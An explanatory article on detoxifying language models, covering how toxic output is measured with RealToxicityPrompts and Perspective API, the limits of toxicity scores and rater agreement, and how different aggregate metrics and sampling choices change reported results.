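# Detoxifying language models: the methods, the toxicity score, and why results barely differ

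## How language models produce toxic text and how they are tested for it

Detoxification means making a language model produce fewer insults, slurs and threats. Most researchers in this area call language toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. They took this definition from software for moderating online comments. The subject took shape around 2019 and 2020, when researchers found that models trained on web pages sometimes continued an innocent half-sentence with abuse. Since then they have tried cleaning the training text, steering the model while it writes, and changing the model itself.

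### How a model writes

A language model is a program that computes, for a given piece of text, what is likely to come next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a number called a logit, and a formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature. Raising T makes the choice of token more varied. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. The starting text is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the continuation.

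In an invented example, the prompt is "The referee was a complete", and the only possible next tokens are "surprise" with a logit of 2, "professional" with 1 and "idiot" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. About one continuation in eleven therefore insults the referee, even though the prompt is harmless and the insult is the least likely option. Many researchers use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability, such as 90%. Here the first two tokens reach 91%, so the insult can no longer occur. A toxicity figure therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

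The logits depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The result, called a base model, continues a text in the way its training text suggests, and may well answer a question with more questions. Developers make an assistant such as ChatGPT by training a base model further on examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and usually also on judgements of which of two answers is better.

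Detoxification papers usually report a figure for the quality of the text as well, because a model can avoid insults by writing gibberish, or nothing. (Du, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *GLaM*, gave every empty continuation a toxicity score of 0.) The usual choice is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

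A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) measures how well the detoxified model predicts WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to check whether detoxification damaged its ability to predict ordinary prose. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) measures how well a second model, LLaMA2-7B, predicts the detoxified model's output, as a proxy for fluency.

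### Where the toxicity comes from

Base language models learn from web text, some of which is abusive. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much toxic text was in the training data of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It used Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. By convention, a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic. GPT-2's training corpus holds about 8 million documents from pages that Reddit users had linked to. An estimated 4.3% of them, or about 340,000, scored as toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. The share was 2.1% in OpenWebText, an open imitation of the same corpus. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.6% for C4, a later web corpus whose makers filtered out pages using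 a list of vulgar words and slurs.

Such percentages depend heavily on the counting method. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that 0.01% of C4 documents are toxic according to a word list and 5.75% according to a classifier, with one toxic sentence enough to count a document as toxic. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) uses a wider definition that includes sexual content and illegal activities, and reports 2.11%.

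Training on toxic text makes a model more toxic. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on only toxic documents, the share of harmless prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 rose from 48% to 77%. Training on cleaner text has a limited benefit. Welbl and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a model they trained on C4, a cleaner dataset. Without a prompt, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 16% for their model and 33% for GPT-2. With a harmless prompt, the chances were similar, at 44% and 48%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training text, because their model was also about ten times larger and had a different design.

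The other source of toxic text is the prompt. Du and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and found that the toxicity of the model's text closely followed that of the prompt. In the original human-written sentences, the second half was slightly less toxic when the first half was more toxic. Part of this contrast comes from how the sentences were chosen (discussed below), but the model did imitate the toxicity of its prompts, and today's assistants still show this pattern. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five assistants had shared publicly. For all five, conversations with more toxic user messages also tended to have more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. These correlations don't establish whether the user or the assistant became toxic first, and some users will have asked for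 the abusive text they got.

### The standard test

To test a model, researchers give it a set of prompts and sample several continuations of each. A classifier scores every continuation for toxicity, and the researchers combine these scores into one or two figures for the whole model.

Gehman and colleagues set the pattern for later tests. They used nucleus sampling at 90% to generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, then scored them with Perspective API. They summarized the scores with two figures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of each prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores as toxic.

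Later users have kept the prompts but changed much of the rest of the test. AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts*, a benchmark page at Stanford, lists results based on 5 continuations per prompt, so they cannot be compared with the original figures. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* uses only an especially difficult subset of the prompts, replaces Perspective API with an open classifier called Detoxify, and reports a plain average of the scores.

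The prompts come from OpenWebText, where toxic sentences are rare. To get enough of them, Gehman and colleagues scored sentences for toxicity and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. They cut each sentence in half, kept the first half as the prompt, and scored the halves separately. Of the prompts, 21,744 scored as toxic and 77,272 did not. The average prompt is about 12 tokens long.

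Half of the full sentences were toxic, but only about 22,000 of the first halves were, so at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are openings of sentences that scored as toxic once complete. These prompts are harmless on their own, but many lead up to toxic text. This also explains why the human continuations in the comparison by Du and colleagues were so toxic after clean openings, because if a toxic sentence starts innocently, its second half must contain the toxic part.

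### What the test found in 2020

Gehman and colleagues ran five models as released, without any detoxification. They tested CTRL, a model that takes a code specifying the kind of text to generate, with its codes for web text and Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
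|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The paper became known for the result in the last column. For about half of the harmless prompts, GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced something toxic at least once in 25 attempts. Size made no visible difference, although the GPT-3 tested had 175 billion weights and the GPT-2 a little over 100 million. For 1,225 prompts, all five models produced at least one continuation with a score of 0.9 or higher. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, and the others tended to end in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

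A model can have a one-half chance of producing toxic text at least once in 25 attempts even if the rate for any single attempt is low. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reran GPT-2 and found that 4.2% of single continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

### Assistants in ordinary use

All five were base models, which few people now use directly. Further training changes the picture a good deal. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. On non-toxic prompts the toxicity figure fell from 20.33% to 2.58%, and on toxic prompts from 98.75% to 62.79%. (They describe this figure as an average score, not as a share of prompts, so it is safer to compare the two versions with each other than with the numbers from 2020.)

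Further training can also reduce the gain. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, gave 1,200 toxic prompts to instruction-tuned models and to versions trained further on worked-out reasoning. Expected toxicity was 17.72% for the instruction-tuned models and 41.93% for the reasoning versions. An explicit instruction to avoid toxic language lowered the second figure only to 40.89%.

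Those tests still use prompts chosen to provoke. The best evidence on everyday use comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which examined about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies and found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 (roughly one in 1,600) and hate in 39.0 (roughly one in 2,600). On difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, GPT-5.4 failed 21.0% of the time for harassment and 5.7% for hate. The choice of prompts alone changed the harassment rate by a factor of more than 300.

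OpenAI's low rates cover only users who let it use their data, and leave out business accounts and software that calls the model directly. Its categories are also narrower than toxicity in the usual sense, since a swearword aimed at nobody counts as neither harassment nor hate. The rates were higher in the public conversations that Yan and colleagues gathered, where Detoxify flagged 1.6% of the assistants' replies and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2%. But they set Detoxify's threshold at 0.1, far below the usual 0.5, and people don't share a random selection of their chats. Toxic replies are a small minority in both sources, and the OpenAI figures are probably closer to what an ordinary ChatGPT user sees.

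### Success that is hard to see in the figures

Detoxification research still mostly uses base models, the older kind. *Detoxification for LLM* tests its method on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B, and three of the four models in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* are also base models. These models produce plenty of toxic text, and the papers report reducing it. All four methods compared in *UniDetox* (2025) lowered GPT-2's toxicity, including on subjects that the detoxification had not covered.

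The toxicity scores in such reports can be surprisingly close together. Every method Gehman and colleagues tried in 2020 lowered GPT-2's toxicity, but on harmless prompts, banning swearwords and slurs lowered the toxicity probability only from 0.48 to 0.43, and training with a "non-toxic" label lowered it to 0.44.

A year later, the scores were clustered near zero instead. Welbl and colleagues filtered their model's output, which lowered the toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 0.44 to 0.05. Also removing the most toxic 15% of the training documents lowered it to 0.02, and removing 78% lowered it to 0.01. Without a prompt, the output filter gave 0.01 whether or not they had also filtered the training text. They questioned how meaningful further improvements would be at scores this low, since the scores came from an imperfect classifier.

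## What counts as toxic and what a toxicity score means

Most of the toxicity figures from 2020 and 2021 come from Perspective API, so they depend on what its maker, Jigsaw, counted as toxic and on how the classifier turns a text into a number. Many other results also depend on Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models.

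### The definition and its neighbours

Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, given earlier, comes from the public page for Perspective API, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. It is about how people talk to each other, and it overlaps only partly with other concerns about language models.

Hate speech attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sexuality. Calling a referee an idiot is toxic but isn't hate speech. Profanity is swearing, whoever or whatever it is aimed at, so a complaint about a stubbed toe can be profane without being toxic. Bias may be visible only across many texts. For example, a model might make nearly every nurse in its stories a woman, even though each story is inoffensive. Welbl and colleagues explicitly excluded such statistical biases from their study. A courteous, accurate guide to making a bomb isn't toxic, so a model can have a very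 low toxicity score and still be dangerous.

Perspective also gives separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks. Some researchers nevertheless use the general toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility, and it can fit badly. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison with human judgements of incivility in congressional tweets. Whatever score the researchers chose as the cut-off, Perspective's F1 never exceeded 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that really were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that the tool flagged, and 1 is perfect.)

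### The instructions to raters

Perspective learned from comments labelled by paid raters, whose definition of toxicity differed from the public one. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) quotes the raters' instructions, which describe a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, but these instructions require only one of the two. Friendly swearing between teammates therefore counts as toxic if a rater finds it rude, even if nobody would leave over it, as does polite condescension that a rater expects to drive someone away.

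Conversation AI, the research initiative behind Perspective, also used "or" when it described the comments that the model treats as toxic. The wording may have varied between rating tasks, though. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at Google and Jigsaw, gives the public wording for its own rating task. When a paper quotes the public definition and then reports Perspective scores, the scores probably cover a wider range of text than the definition.

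Whether toxic comments drive people away seems to depend on who is reading. Jigsaw justified its project with a Pew Research Center survey, in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of over 57 million comments to Wikipedia's volunteer editors, which found that toxic comments could substantially reduce the editors' productivity. But Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. Toxic conversations on Twitter also tended to attract more replies than others.

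Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Jigsaw mistook a reaction that varies between readers for a property of the text. But these findings can all be true, because the Wikipedia editors were the targets of the comments, while most people scrolling through a feed are onlookers. The public definition requires only that "someone" would leave, and the target of an insult may leave while the audience grows. The stronger objection is the practical one that a rater has to guess how a stranger would react to a comment, usually without knowing who that stranger is.

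### How labels become a score

Rieder and Skop describe how Jigsaw built the original model. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label per comment. It then converted each comment's words into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and trained a neural network to predict the label. The toxicity score of a new text is the network's output.

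The network's only input is the text, and according to Hartmann and colleagues, it uses only the first 501 characters. That covers the 20-token continuations in the standard test. But an insult in the third paragraph of an assistant's long answer may not affect the score.

A toxicity score measures the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how severe the text is. Welbl and colleagues point out that a text scoring 0.7 is therefore not necessarily more severe than one scoring 0.5. "You are an idiot" can score higher than a veiled death threat because almost everyone recognises the insult. Jigsaw offers a separate model for severe toxicity.

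Strictly, a higher expected maximum toxicity means that the classifier assigns a higher probability of toxicity to the worst-case outputs. Gehman and colleagues explained their metric less precisely, writing that a higher value means more toxic worst-case outputs.

### How much raters disagree

The single label hides how much annotators disagree about what is toxic. When Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of their model's continuations, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues had five trained annotators label the same 1,000 tweets using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity (*Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, 2020). The number of tweets each annotator labelled toxic ranged from 12 to 103.

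Some of the disagreement comes from who the raters are. Goyal and colleagues showed 25,500 news comments to three groups of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control group who were neither. Five people from each group rated each comment. The African American average differed from the control average by at least one point on the four-point toxicity scale for 12.4% of the comments, and the LGBTQ average did for 12.5%. The groups largely agreed about profanity, where both figures were only 0.8% on a three-point scale.

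Neither group was much stricter or more lenient than the control group overall. Some of the differences must be due to chance, since two groups of five similar people would also disagree about some comments. But 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those with no difference, and chance alone wouldn't produce that pattern.

Toxicity ratings can be more closely linked to raters' beliefs than to their race. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts, including five that were racist towards Black people but contained no swearwords. Black participants found these five slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 and 3.59 out of 5). The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the five posts (correlation −0.51). More conservative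 participants also found them less offensive (correlation −0.37), and were more likely to find posts in African American English toxic.

The first study used only fifteen posts, but a second, with 571 posts and 173 raters, again linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts. Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. On anti-Black posts, the scores were closer to the ratings given by people with more racist beliefs.

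Personal experience also seems to affect what people consider toxic. In a larger survey, reported in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic.

Developers can preserve disagreement among raters instead of averaging their ratings. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) relabelled 1,983 posts from one of Jigsaw's public datasets and kept every rater's answer. Five ratings per post were enough to capture meaningful disagreement and help distinguish it from mistakes.

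### Is the score a probability?

Gehman et al. and Welbl et al. both interpret Perspective's score as the probability that a text is toxic. Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from raw scores to the share of toxic examples at each level. If a classifier is well calibrated, 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 are toxic. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, defines the score slightly differently. Under that definition, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic.

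Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a sample in which half the texts were toxic. The calibration holds only for collections with a similar share of toxic texts, and in most collections the share is far lower.

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. In terms of odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't), it is:

odds that a text with this score is toxic = strength of the evidence × odds for a text picked at random

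In a half-toxic sample, the odds for a random text are 1. A score of 0.7 therefore represents evidence of strength 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, which means that such a score is 2.33 times as common among toxic texts as among harmless ones. Now suppose that only 2% of texts are toxic. The odds for a random text are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by 2.33 gives odds of 0.0476, which is a probability of about 4.5%. For a score s and a share of toxic texts π, the general formula is:

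p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

| Score | Chance that the text is toxic, if 50% of texts are | If 10% are | If 2% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 84% | 50% |

When toxic text is this rare, a text must score 0.98 to have an even chance of being toxic. The usual threshold of 0.5 is far too low for that, which matters a great deal for detoxified models, whose false positives are discussed later.

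The calculation assumes that only the proportion of toxic texts changes, and that both the toxic and the harmless texts resemble those in Jigsaw's sample. This is doubtful for text written by a language model, since Perspective was trained on human comments. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that three of its authors agreed with Perspective's scores on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2.

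Vidgen and colleagues measured calibration directly on 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British election, with 50 from each twentieth of the Perspective scale. If each score had been the probability that the tweet was toxic, about 500 tweets would have been toxic, nearly five times as many as the strictest annotator found. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a 20% chance that most annotators would call the tweet toxic. This is close to the 21% in the table, but it doesn't confirm the formula, because the annotators may also have been stricter or more lenient than Jigsaw's raters.

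So the critics are right about ordinary text, because the score is at best a probability for a collection in which half the texts are toxic. Vidgen and colleagues thought the calibration was meant only to keep 0.8 useful as a cut-off for moderators whenever Jigsaw updated the model.

The scores still rank texts usefully. In the same test, a randomly chosen toxic tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 90% of the time. Using Perspective to compare two models on the same prompts is therefore safer than taking a toxic fraction of 5% to mean that 5% of a model's texts are toxic. Even the comparison can be wrong if detoxification changes which kinds of harmless text the model writes.

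### Hard cases

"I am a gay man" is harmless under any reading of the definition, but it scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. Jigsaw also reported in a slide presentation that a naively trained model scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82. Words like "gay" appeared more often in the abusive training comments than in the others, so the network learned to treat the words as a sign of abuse. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw responded by listing 51 identity terms and adding Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as examples of harmless text. This worked well for the chosen terms, but the method depends on someone choosing which terms to include.

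Reclaimed slurs are harder to score, because the same word can be abusive or affectionate depending on who says it to whom, and Perspective has no information about either person. Goyal and colleagues cite a study in which harmless tweets by drag queens were more likely to score as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. Welbl and colleagues argue that reclaimed slurs aren't safe in a language model's output, because a model belongs to no group, although they accept that some applications may be exceptions. A high score for a reclaimed slur can therefore be a mistake when moderating what people write but correct when testing a model.

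Context also matters for counterspeech, meaning replies that condemn abuse and often quote it. Researchers from Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and two other universities built a test that included such replies, and Perspective classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of them correctly, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. An assistant's explanation of why a phrase is offensive could be misclassified in the same way. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* reports that people judged a higher share of texts toxic when they had contextual information.

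A politely worded stereotype can be toxic and still get a low toxicity score. In one post that Sap and colleagues used, the writer dislikes Black doctors and calls this a preference. The post contains no rude word, but it fits the definition of toxicity because it is disrespectful and could easily make someone leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate of this kind. If detoxification made a model's prejudices more polite without removing them, the score would still improve.

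The usual test can create a toxic word by cutting off a longer one. It stops a model after 20 tokens, and Welbl and colleagues noticed that a leftover "ass" could trigger the classifier. When they repeated their tests with longer texts and dropped unfinished sentences, the results were similar overall, so this flaw probably has little effect on the results.

The same insult can also score very differently in two languages, so a threshold of 0.5 is not the same standard in every language. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. German text can score higher than its English translation. Nogara and colleagues collected German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, and their median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012 after machine translation into English. Most of that gap must come from how Perspective handles German rather than from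 translation softening the insults, because Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation.

### Other scorers

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, so researchers now have to choose another scorer. Hartmann and colleagues describe the main options.

| Scorer | Who defines what is toxic | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw, through its training data | Treats swearing as toxic whatever the intent |
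| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI, with 13 fixed categories | OpenAI can change the model at any time |
| Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Whoever writes the policy | Results depend on the policy's wording |
| A general model as judge | Whoever writes the prompt | Results depend on the prompt, the model and its settings |

Detoxify is the closest replacement for Perspective. Its makers trained it on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, so its scores reflect much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Researchers can keep a copy and run the same version years later. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its makers warn that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

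OpenAI's endpoint is free and easy to use, as Perspective was, but it leaves researchers just as dependent on one company. Its categories differ from Jigsaw's. On the shared chats described earlier, it flagged twice as many replies as Detoxify did, so the two tools' figures aren't directly comparable.

Guard models are language models trained to check text against a written policy. The policy can address some of the hard cases, for example by allowing quoted abuse in a reply that condemns it. A general model such as GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI used to grade ChatGPT's replies, can follow the same kind of instructions. Both kinds of model can take the conversation into account if the researcher supplies it. But two teams with different policies are measuring different things, so Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers who use a model as a judge to publish its system prompt and settings.

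It is less clear which of these scorers agrees best with people. Hartmann and colleagues compared the tools' design and documentation but didn't test them against human ratings. They cite a 2025 study of real-world hate speech detection in which Perspective performed very poorly but still beat classifiers from academic research. This is a reason not to assume a newer tool is more accurate.

Researchers can check a scorer on their own texts with the method that Vidgen and colleagues used. They run the scorer, pick texts evenly across the range of scores, have several people label them, and fit a curve that converts each score into a probability. For the election tweets, about 1,000 labelled texts were enough for a usable curve. On tweets held back for checking, the curve reduced the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual label) from 0.25 to 0.06,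 where 0 is perfect. Much of that gain probably came from lowering scores that were far too high. The curve doesn't improve the scorer's ranking of texts, and researchers need a new one whenever the kind of text changes, including when they detoxify the model.

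## How many scores become one figure for a model

A test with n prompts and k continuations of each produces n × k toxicity scores. Researchers reduce these to one figure for the model, usually in one of three ways. The same text from GPT-2 can give a result of 48% or a few percent, depending on which way they use.

### Three ways to summarise the scores

Let s(i, j) be the score of continuation j of prompt i. The three figures are:

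- expected maximum toxicity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j)
- toxicity probability = (number of prompts with maxⱼ s(i, j) ≥ 0.5) / n
- toxic fraction = (number of continuations with s(i, j) ≥ 0.5) / (n × k)

The first two figures come from the standard test described earlier. Toxic fraction is the main toxicity figure in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that runs many models through the same tests, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023).

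Suppose two models each write 25 continuations for each of 100 prompts. Model A writes one toxic continuation for each of 50 prompts. Model B writes 25 toxic continuations for each of two prompts and none for the other 98. Both have a toxic fraction of 2% (50 texts out of 2,500), but the toxicity probability is 50% for A and 2% for B.

The three figures also measure different kinds of improvement. If a detoxification method reduces a prompt's toxic continuations from ten to five, the toxic fraction for that prompt halves, but the toxicity probability stays the same because it falls only when none of a prompt's 25 continuations is toxic. Expected maximum toxicity depends only on each prompt's most toxic continuation, and it can improve even if no continuation crosses the threshold, for example when a prompt's highest score falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

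Looking only at the most toxic text can reveal a difference that an average hides. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) sampled 20 GPT-2 continuations for each of several Wikipedia sentence openings about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. Toxicity was 1.32 times as high for Hispanic and Latino Americans as for European Americans when they counted only the most toxic continuation of each prompt, but 1.05 times as high when they counted the ten most toxic.

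### Why 48% and 2.6% can describe the same model

Toxicity probability rises with the number of attempts. If every continuation has the same chance p of being toxic, the chance that all k are harmless is (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On harmless prompts, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48, meaning that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic for 48% of the prompts. If every continuation has the same independent chance p of being toxic, then 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.48 and p is about 2.6%, or one continuation in 39.

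In reality some prompts are much riskier than others, so the average is at least 2.6%. A prompt with 20 toxic continuations adds no more to the toxicity probability than a prompt with one. (The bound follows from Jensen's inequality, because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is a concave function of p.) The rerun of GPT-2 mentioned earlier is consistent with this bound, since 4.2% of single continuations were toxic.

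The table compares two invented sets of prompts that both give 48% at k = 25. In the first, every prompt has a rate of 2.6%. In the second, 40% of the prompts have a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of 0.8%.

| Continuations per prompt | Toxicity probability, identical prompts | Toxicity probability, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 12% | 19% |
| 10 | 23% | 31% |
| 25 | 48% | 48% |
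| 100 | 93% | 73% |

Pozzobon and colleagues list all three figures for each model in HELM's results, so the bound can be checked. Meta's OPT-175B wrote something toxic for 9.3% of the harmless prompts. HELM uses five continuations per prompt, so at least 1.9% of the model's continuations must have been toxic. The actual fraction was 2.4%. On toxic prompts, the minimum was 5.5% and the actual fraction was 8.1%.

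Expected maximum toxicity also rises with k. For GPT-2 without a prompt, it was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100. The toxic fraction doesn't rise with k, because extra continuations add to both the number of toxic texts and the total.

### PPLM: ten attempts against twenty-five

The number of continuations sampled per prompt affects one of the best-known results in the field. Gehman and colleagues tested PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it writes. On harmless prompts its toxicity probability was 0.17, the lowest of any method they tried, compared with 0.48 for plain GPT-2. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation and GPT-2 took 0.2, so they sampled 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM and 25 for the other methods. The caption of their results table gives 25 for all methods, and neither the paper nor its appendix mentions a correction.

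Unless the code made a correction that the paper doesn't mention, PPLM had an easier test because it was scored on fewer continuations per prompt. With 10 continuations, GPT-2 would have scored about 0.23 if all prompts were equally likely to lead to toxic text, and higher if they weren't. PPLM's apparent reduction of nearly two thirds may therefore have been as small as a quarter.

The count can't explain the whole gap, however. By the same formula, PPLM would have scored at most 0.37 with 25 continuations, still well below 0.48. There is also a gap without a prompt. Every text then starts from the same point, so the formula is exact, and it converts GPT-2 medium's score of 0.45 with 25 texts to 0.21 with 10, compared with PPLM's 0.05.

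PPLM's run also used GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, instead of the smallest GPT-2. This probably made little difference on harmless prompts, where GPT-2 medium scored 0.47 without detoxification. The PPLM run chose each token from the 10 most probable ones, while the other methods used nucleus sampling at 90%. That narrower choice could have caused some of the remaining gap.

Two teams tested PPLM again in 2021, this time with 25 continuations and nucleus sampling for both PPLM and the baseline. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues found practically no effect with GPT-2 Large, while Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind found a large effect with their own model.

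| Test on harmless prompts | Model | Continuations, baseline and PPLM | Baseline | PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2 small (baseline), GPT-2 medium (PPLM) | 25 and 10 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | 25 and 25 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4-billion-weight model trained on C4 | 25 and 25 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Chance is unlikely to explain why the two later tests disagree. Liu and colleagues ran PPLM on only 1,000 prompts, but a sample of that size would rarely be off by more than about three percentage points, and DeepMind found a reduction of 19 points.

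The strength of the steering is a more plausible explanation. PPLM repeatedly adjusts the model's internal activity before each token, and the user chooses the size and number of adjustments. Liu and colleagues made 10 adjustments with a step size of 0.20. They chose these settings using just 20 prompts, as the best compromise between low toxicity and fluency. DeepMind's team made 15 adjustments with a step size of 15, and looked for the lowest toxicity that kept the model's predictions close to the original. A given step size may not have the same effect in two different models. PPLM did change GPT-2 Large's text, since its perplexity rose from 25.45 to 32.58, but it did not reduce toxicity.

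The other possible explanation is the models, which differed in design and training text. Each team had to train a new toxicity classifier to fit its own model, so one classifier may have steered its model better than the other.

*Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) also tested PPLM on GPT-2 Large, with both PPLM and the baseline choosing each token from the 10 most probable. PPLM lowered the average toxicity score from 0.216 to 0.187 on story-writing prompts and from 0.492 to 0.460 on very toxic ones. The text also became far less varied, and its diversity score on the story prompts fell from 54 to 13.

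PPLM did little for GPT-2 Large in two tests but clearly helped DeepMind's model. None of these papers varied the steering strength, the model and the sampling one at a time, so the cause of the difference is still unknown. The 2020 figures exaggerate PPLM's advantage over GPT-2, and they don't justify ranking it above methods that had 25 attempts.

### Other choices that change the figure

**Sampling settings.** Restricting a model to more likely tokens can lower or raise its measured toxicity, depending on the prompt. Xu and colleagues found that on story prompts, GPT-2 Large became less toxic at lower temperatures, because toxic words were mostly among the improbable tokens. On very toxic prompts it became more toxic, because toxic words were often among the most likely next tokens. Changing the number of tokens the model could choose from made little difference on the story prompts, where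 average toxicity was 0.216 with 10 tokens, 0.206 with 20 and 0.209 with 40.

For later chat models, the wording of the request can affect the toxicity figure much more than the decoding method does. *DecodingTrust* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 1,200 most toxic prompts in four templates. Switching between nucleus sampling and greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, changed the figures by at most 0.03. GPT-4's figure was 0.17 with one template and 0.76 with another.

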